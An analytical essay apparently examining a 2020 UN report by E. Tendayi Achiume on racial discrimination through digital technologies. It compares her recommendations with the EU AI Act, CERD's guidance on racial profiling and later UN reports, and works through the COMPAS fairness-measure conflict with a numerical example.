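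This meets only part of Achiume's request. The warehouse company could check its interview rates by ethnicity, but article 4a would not oblige it to publish them, and outside researchers could not see the records. The exception also came into force well before the matching duty, which will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. For hiring and policing software, this duty begins on 2 December 2027. The EU started the exception earlier so that developers could use it to prepare.

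### Controls on public systems

Achiume wants governments to assess a system's effect on racial equality before any public authority adopts it. She writes that a mainly voluntary assessment scheme "will not suffice". Representatives of marginalised groups should help design and implement the system. Public bodies should use only systems that outsiders can audit. She considers Canada's rules on automated decisions by federal bodies an important first step.

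*Article 27* of the AI Act, which the Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk, comes close to the first of these demands. Before using most kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong, and send the results to the supervising authority. Banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness and companies that use it to price life and health insurance must do the same. An ordinary private employer, such as the warehouse company, does not have to make this assessment.

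Unlike Achiume's proposal, article 27 of the EU's AI Act does not require anyone to consult the people affected or involve them in the design. Governments might add such a requirement. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article sets a minimum standard that national authorities may exceed.

The assessments were due to become compulsory in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The amendments also let organisations reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment, which should save work but could encourage them to treat discrimination as a question of privacy. Systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the new rules apply have until August 2030 to comply. Many systems already used in welfare offices and police stations could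 therefore escape the rules until then.

Achiume says that some uses may need an outright ban until the risk of harm is "sufficiently mitigated", but she does not say how to measure that or who would decide. The AI Act permanently bans a few practices, including using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this ban does not apply when a system supports a human judgement that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also does not cover software that predicts where crime will happen without profiling individuals. An EU police force could therefore lawfully draw maps like PredPol's, and might be able to keep a ranked list of suspects like London's Gangs Violence Matrix if officers had verifiable facts about each person.

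The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year later no authority had announced any action to enforce it or the Act's other bans. The Act also allows companies to export banned systems outside the EU, as the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) points out. This is a serious gap from Achiume's point of view, since she worries about the effects of rich countries' technology in poorer ones.

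Her example of a good ban is San Francisco's, which in May 2019 forbade city departments to use face recognition. The ban has been hard to apply. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run face recognition searches for them at least five times, though none of the searches produced a match. The same ordinance also required departments to get the approval of the city's legislators for other surveillance technology. Voters weakened that requirement in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use a new technology for a year before seeking approval.

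Achiume does not rank her recommendations, although few governments could carry them all out at once. Some depend on others. Impact assessments and audits both need data on race to measure racial disparities, so a government that took her advice would have to settle the dispute over statistics early. A ban does not need this data, so it is the quickest measure available when the likely harm is severe.

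### Companies and reparation

Most of the systems Achiume describes come from private companies, and she accepts that international human rights law directly binds only states. She therefore argues that states must regulate companies closely and ensure a remedy when companies discriminate. The clearest support for this is article 2(1)(d) of ICERD, which requires states to end racial discrimination "by any persons, group or organization". Her argument would have been stronger if she had cited it when discussing companies, where she relies mainly on guidance from UN committees. The rejected warehouse applicants would still have to sue under national law, but a state that gave them no effective way to do so would breach the treaty.

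Companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under the principles, a company should assess its impact, act on what it finds, track the results and report on them. Achiume wants this process to begin while engineers are still designing a product, and to cover its data as well as its algorithms. She distrusts voluntary codes of ethics. She warns that companies may refer to human rights for publicity, and that when the stakes are high, they will tend to put their duties to shareholders above the rights of people who cannot hold them to account. She calls relying on companies to regulate themselves "a mistake", and wants states to tie ethics codes to binding law.

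Binding rules for companies have advanced unevenly. Achiume welcomed a European plan to make human rights checks compulsory for large companies. The EU adopted a directive requiring such checks in 2024 but has since narrowed and delayed it. According to the UN Human Rights Council, the Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first binding international treaty in the field, but each state that joins can decide how far, if at all, its measures apply to companies not acting for a public authority.

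Achiume also asks states to work with companies, through binding rules if necessary, so that racial and ethnic minorities take part in every decision about design and use. She wants a "genuine shift in power" rather than a few token appointments. The evidence that diverse teams write less biased code is weak, but the principle that people should have a say in systems that govern them does not depend on it. Achiume does not say how many seats or what powers would be enough, so a company could easily claim to have complied.

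Her last recommendations list five forms of reparation. In the warehouse case, restitution could mean considering the rejected applicants again, and compensation could cover lost wages. Rehabilitation could include legal help or psychological care. Satisfaction could be a public admission of what happened, and guarantees of non-repetition could include new software and outside checks. The list comes from UN principles of 2005 on gross violations of human rights and serious violations of the laws of war. Achiume applies it to all racial discrimination by digital systems without explaining why a biased job filter belongs in the same category. She did not need to extend the principles this far, because article 6 of ICERD already gives victims of racial discrimination a right to seek "just and adequate reparation or satisfaction" for any damage.

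She adds that companies such as the seven "super platforms", which include Google and Tencent, have an important role in providing reparation, but she does not determine which of them owe it.

Compensation also raises a problem that she does not discuss. If the warehouse company had interviewed minority applicants at the majority's rate, it would have seen 60 of them instead of 30. So 30 people lost an interview, but nobody can tell which of the 170 rejected applicants they were. If national law allowed it, a court could compensate all 170 for losing a chance of about 18% at an interview. Correcting the software would protect future applicants without anyone having to identify the 30.

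## Use of the report by UN bodies and in research on algorithmic fairness

UN human rights bodies have quoted and cited Achiume's report several times since 2020. There is much less evidence that it has changed how states regulate AI or how computer scientists study fairness. A quotation or footnote shows that a later author used the report, at least for that point. But the same recommendation can appear in two documents because both took it from a third, and a later resolution may not have drawn on the report at all.

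### Reactions in 2020

Achiume presented her findings to the Human Rights Council by video message in July 2020 (UN Geneva, 2020). In the same session, states discussed three more of her reports, on neo-Nazism and on her visits to Qatar and the Netherlands. Brusco (2020) describes the debate in *Tackling Racial Discrimination Related to Emerging Digital Technology*, written for the Geneva International Centre for Justice, a campaign group that took part. Many states agreed that technology is not neutral and called for transparency and regulation. When the European Union asked what the first priority should be, Achiume named structural and indirect discrimination. Burkina Faso, speaking for the African Group, wanted companies, especially those in richer countries, to take responsibility for respecting human rights. The State of Palestine praised the report on behalf of the Arab Group and asked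 how to combat racism against people living under occupation.

According to Brusco, China spoke for another group of countries about the unequal toll of Covid-19 and the Durban Declaration, the UN's 2001 programme against racism. She records no reply to Achiume's description of the surveillance of Uighurs. The Centre objected that "certain states" were using biometrics to track ethnic groups, but did not name them. The debate is weak evidence of the report's influence, because such sessions end without a vote and a government could agree that technology is not neutral without mentioning its own systems.

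Campaigners responded in more detail in Amnesty International's *Joint civil society statement* (2020), published on 15 July with the backing of six organisations, a UCLA research centre and four scholars. Jansen Reventlow (2020) reports in *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of Racial Discrimination Exacerbated by Technology* that another 80 organisations and 55 individuals had signed by September. Several of the first signatories had helped to shape the report. The AI Now Institute had published West and colleagues' study, the Association for Progressive Communications had sent Achiume a submission, and the UCLA centre had hosted one of her expert meetings. Their support is better evidence that she spoke for an existing movement than that she won over new people.

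The signatories also went further than Achiume, who accepts temporary bans. Their statement calls for outright bans on technologies with significant racially discriminatory effects, and adds that some may always have such effects, however accurate they become. Its examples include face recognition, emotion recognition and "so-called predictive analytics". The last category is far too broad for a ban. Read literally, it includes the corrected health-care algorithm, which would direct more help to sick Black patients than the original did.

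### Achiume's reports on borders

Achiume herself has made the most use of the report. She wrote in 2020 that she would mention migrants and refugees only briefly because she planned a separate report on them for the UN General Assembly, which she delivered that November as A/75/590. She followed it with a longer treatment for the Human Rights Council, *Racial and xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies* (Achiume, 2021), which she describes as a development of the 2020 analysis. In it, she refers readers to the 2020 analysis for an explanation of how digital systems come to discriminate.

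Non-citizens have fewer legal protections than citizens, and border officials in most countries have wide powers that courts cannot review. The remedies Achiume recommended in 2020 are therefore hardest to obtain at borders, where she thinks governments experiment most freely. She also criticises UN agencies. Her examples include the World Food Programme's $45 million contract with the data company Palantir, which critics said exposed the data of 92 million aid recipients.

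Achiume's legal case is weaker where people are sorted by nationality. At Dublin airport, travellers with electronic passports from the EU and a few other countries can use automatic gates, while everyone else must see an immigration officer. Achiume points out that the favoured nationalities are mostly those of white, affluent countries. But in February 2021 the International Court of Justice held, in Qatar v. United Arab Emirates, that "national origin" in ICERD does not include a person's current nationality. Someone challenging the gates under the treaty would have to show that they discriminate by race or ethnicity, and that the link between nationality and race or ethnicity was more than incidental.

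Some of the evidence is also weaker than her wording suggests. She writes that "smart-border" technology on the US-Mexico border has increased migrant deaths, which have more than doubled since its introduction. Her explanation, that people take more dangerous routes to avoid sensors, is plausible. But the doubling alone does not show that the technology caused the increase, because the number of people crossing and the places where they cross change for many other reasons.

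In her 2021 report, Achiume adds a warning about racial statistics, recalling that the organisers of the Rwandan genocide relied on identity cards that recorded who was Tutsi. She does not withdraw her earlier advice to collect such data.

### CERD's guidance on racial profiling

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), the 18 independent experts who monitor how states apply ICERD, cites the report in General Recommendation 36, its guidance on racial profiling by the police, adopted in November 2020. This citation carries the most legal weight. *General Recommendation No. 36 (2020) on Preventing and Combating Racial Profiling*, an introduction to the text by the Zurich law professor Moeckli (2022), explains that such recommendations do not bind states, but that states and complainants often invoke them and courts occasionally do.

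CERD cites Achiume twice. The first footnote supports its warning that new technology may reproduce and reinforce bias. The second cites paragraph 14 of her report for the statement that face recognition identifies people by the geometry of their faces, but that paragraph does not mention this subject. CERD may have meant paragraph 14 of the High Commissioner's 2018 report on privacy, which it cites two footnotes later. Only the first footnote is good evidence that the committee used her argument.

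The timing also limits how much her report could have influenced CERD's text on profiling. CERD held a public discussion of the subject in 2017 and began deliberating on the text in 2019, before her report existed. Some of the resemblance comes from shared sources. Both documents cite the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of sentencing software, a paper on big data by the EU's rights agency, and the Toronto Declaration, in which Amnesty International and Access Now applied equality law to machine learning in 2018.

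Moeckli considers CERD's General Recommendation 36 the first document from an international human rights body to deal thoroughly with algorithmic profiling. He notes that Achiume had already written about digital discrimination but had not focused on law enforcement, and he refers readers to her three paragraphs on predictive policing. This seems fair, since she covers many more fields, while CERD gives more detailed guidance on policing. It asks governments to let researchers and campaign groups inspect the code of profiling systems, and to consider a supervised trial before introducing face recognition nationally. It also encourages them to consider ways for groups to enforce their rights together, which would help people who see only their own case and not the pattern. CERD is milder than Achiume on companies, since it wants states to "encourage" human rights checks by firms that sell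 profiling systems to the police, whereas she wanted states to require them.

Moeckli objects mainly to CERD's definition of racial profiling, which covers reliance on race "to any degree". This would include officers who look for a suspect of a particular skin colour because a witness described him that way. For algorithms, the definition is too narrow. Software that forecasts crime from postcodes need not use race at all, so CERD has to deal with proxies separately.

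### The UN reports of 2024 and 2026

Ashwini K.P., the Indian academic who succeeded Achiume as Special Rapporteur in 2022, makes the clearest direct use of the report. In *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024), she quotes the opening of Achiume's paragraph 12, including the statement that technology is "never neutral", and builds her report on AI around it. She cites other paragraphs on the industry's lack of diversity, criminal justice, and the contracts and property rights that shield software from scrutiny.

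She cites Achiume's paragraph on Prometea, a program that suggests rulings in simple cases in Buenos Aires, to illustrate the problem of opaque software. Judges approved its suggestions 96% of the time, and Achiume feared that they were trusting it because it seemed objective. But judges would also approve most suggestions if the program handled disputes over taxi licences correctly, and Achiume conceded that nobody could know its effect on minorities. The citation supports the point about opacity but isn't evidence of racial harm.

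Ashwini K.P. extends Achiume's analysis to generative AI. She observes that language models favour English and only a handful of the world's roughly 6,000 languages have good training data. Pupils who speak other languages could be at a disadvantage as schools adopt these models. She also warns that tools for detecting AI-written homework may be biased. These are reasonable concerns in 2024, but she presents them as risks and gives no measurement of a racial effect for either.

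Her report reveals more about what governments had done with Achiume's advice. Four years on, she finds regulation "largely" insufficient and inattentive to racial bias. She regrets that even the interim report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI did not mention the risk of racial discrimination. In her conclusion, she first recalls that Achiume told states to reject a "colour-blind" approach, but a few lines later mistakenly refers to "prior calls for a 'colour-blind' approach".

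In June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on what states must do to prevent harm from AI. Much of its advice resembles Achiume's. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists recommendations for impact assessments throughout a system's life, public participation, and a halt to deployment in policing, welfare and border control where states cannot mitigate the risks. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* adds independent audits and public registers of the systems that authorities use.

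The legal reasoning is different, however. As García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the High Commissioner starts from due diligence, a state's general duty to take reasonable steps against harm that it knows about or ought to foresee. International courts and tribunals developed this duty in older disputes, including one over pollution from a Canadian smelter. None of the three summaries mentions Achiume. Summaries leave out footnotes, so the High Commissioner may still cite her, but the similar recommendations could easily have come from the many other UN documents on the subject.

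The High Commissioner's approach could still give Achiume's report a practical use, because a state cannot credibly plead ignorance of a risk that researchers have already documented. A government that received the report in 2020 would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen racial bias in a policing system it bought later. García Salamanca adds that the standard in effect makes states show that deployment is safe, so victims need not prove harm first, but he notes that the High Commissioner proposes no binding way to enforce it.

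On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* describes it as the Council's first resolution on AI and human rights. The resolution came six years after Achiume's report, but the timing alone is not evidence that she influenced it.

### What the report took from fairness research

Research on algorithmic fairness defines, measures and tries to reduce unequal treatment by algorithms. Achiume's complaint that the field neglects injustice in the wider society came partly from the field itself. Her footnote cites two 2019 papers, including *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* by Selbst, Boyd and colleagues, some of them computer scientists. That paper describes five traps for researchers who treat fairness as a property of software. One is to study the algorithm without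 the people who act on its results. A team could make a risk score used in sentencing equally accurate for every group and still not know whether the sentences were fair, because judges might follow the score for some defendants and override it for others.

The other paper is *Decentering Technology in Discourse on Discrimination*, by Gangadharan and Niklas. They interviewed people from European civil society groups, and argue that researchers should start with the discrimination people face and treat technology as only one part of it. Achiume adopts this order of priorities. Her 2020 report therefore took ideas from fairness research.

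### Why fairness measures conflict

The best-known dispute in research on algorithmic fairness concerns software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica examined one such program, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated about 45% of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23% of white people. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high score meant much the same for both groups, since about 60% of the people with such scores in each group reoffended.

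In a hypothetical example of how that can happen, there are two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second reoffend. In both groups, the software flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| Per 1,000 people | First group | Second group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
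| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the software flags anyway. It follows from the other figures:

false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − p)/p × s

Here r is the group's reoffending rate, p is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. With p and s both at 60%, the last two terms multiply to 0.4. The first term is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, which gives false positive rates of 40% and 10%. Whenever reoffending rates differ between groups and the software wrongly flags some people, it cannot equalise p, s and the false positive rate at once.

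Suppose better data cut the first group's false positive rate to 10% while the software still flagged 300 of its reoffenders. The software would wrongly flag only 50 people in that group, so 86% of those flagged would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second group. Removing the inequality in false positive rates would therefore make a flag stronger evidence against a member of the first group than against a member of the second.

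Achiume discusses these tools in paragraph 43 without mentioning the conflict. She cites ProPublica's article only to say that the developers intended to make justice more objective. CERD also cites the article without mentioning the conflict. Ashwini K.P. repeats the finding that the software wrongly labelled Black people as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people, but leaves out the company's reply.

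Achiume questions the figures on which both sides rely. Quoting a submission from a New York University centre, she argues that factors such as prior arrests, a parent's criminal record and "community disorganization" reflect disadvantage and police presence more than a defendant's behaviour. The outcome the software predicts has the same problem, because the records usually show who was arrested again, not who offended again. Suppose that 60% of people in both groups commit another crime, but the police arrest five in six of those offenders in the first group and only one in three in the second. The recorded rates would be 50% and 20%, as in the table. In the records, 400 undetected offenders in the second group would also appear law-abiding, compared with 100 in the first.

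In that case, the difference that causes the conflict would come from policing. Comparing error rates could not reveal this, because every such comparison assumes the arrest records are accurate. Achiume does not show how much of the actual gap comes from policing. As with predictive policing, the distortion is probably greater for drug arrests than for crimes that victims report.

Her legal argument doesn't settle which measure a court should prefer. A person who would not have reoffended but spends longer in prison because of a false positive suffers a serious harm, and in the example that risk is four times as high in the first group. This looks like the kind of discriminatory effect ICERD forbids. A government could answer that the software treats equal risks equally, and that the reoffending rates explain the gap. Under the International Court of Justice's 2024 ruling, that answer might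 succeed if those rates had nothing to do with race. Achiume's point about arrest records matters most here because it challenges the government's explanation of the gap.

She also leaves open what should replace the scores. If governments banned them, they would not have to choose between measures, but judges would still have to predict who is dangerous, and their errors may be just as unequal and harder to count. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) suggest using data instead to find out what leads people to offend and which forms of help reduce it. If a flag led to drug treatment instead of a longer sentence, a false positive would do much less damage. Their approach fits Achiume's emphasis on how institutions use a system, although she does not propose it.

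### Human rights and race in later fairness research

Achiume's report seems to have had little influence on technical research on fairness. Some later papers take similar positions, but they could have drawn on older sources. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) argues that the field assumes a consensus about values that does not exist, and proposes universal human rights as a common basis. Under this approach, researchers would first ask who is harmed and which of their rights are at stake, and only then examine a machine's bias. Achiume would agree, but the Toronto Declaration had already connected human rights law to machine learning two years before her report.

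*Algorithmic Fairness and Color-Blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) comes closer to Achiume's central theme. It connects fairness research with work on colour-blind racism, a term popularised by the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva for explanations of racial inequality that leave out racism. This idea is broader than the colour-blind policy Achiume rejects. Researchers could meet her demand for data by recording every defendant's race and comparing error rates, yet still treat a difference in arrest rates between racial groups as a plain fact about those groups. Watson-Daniels finds that fairness research remains mostly disconnected from scholarship on racism. If so, the field had not yet made the change Achiume asked for four years earlier.
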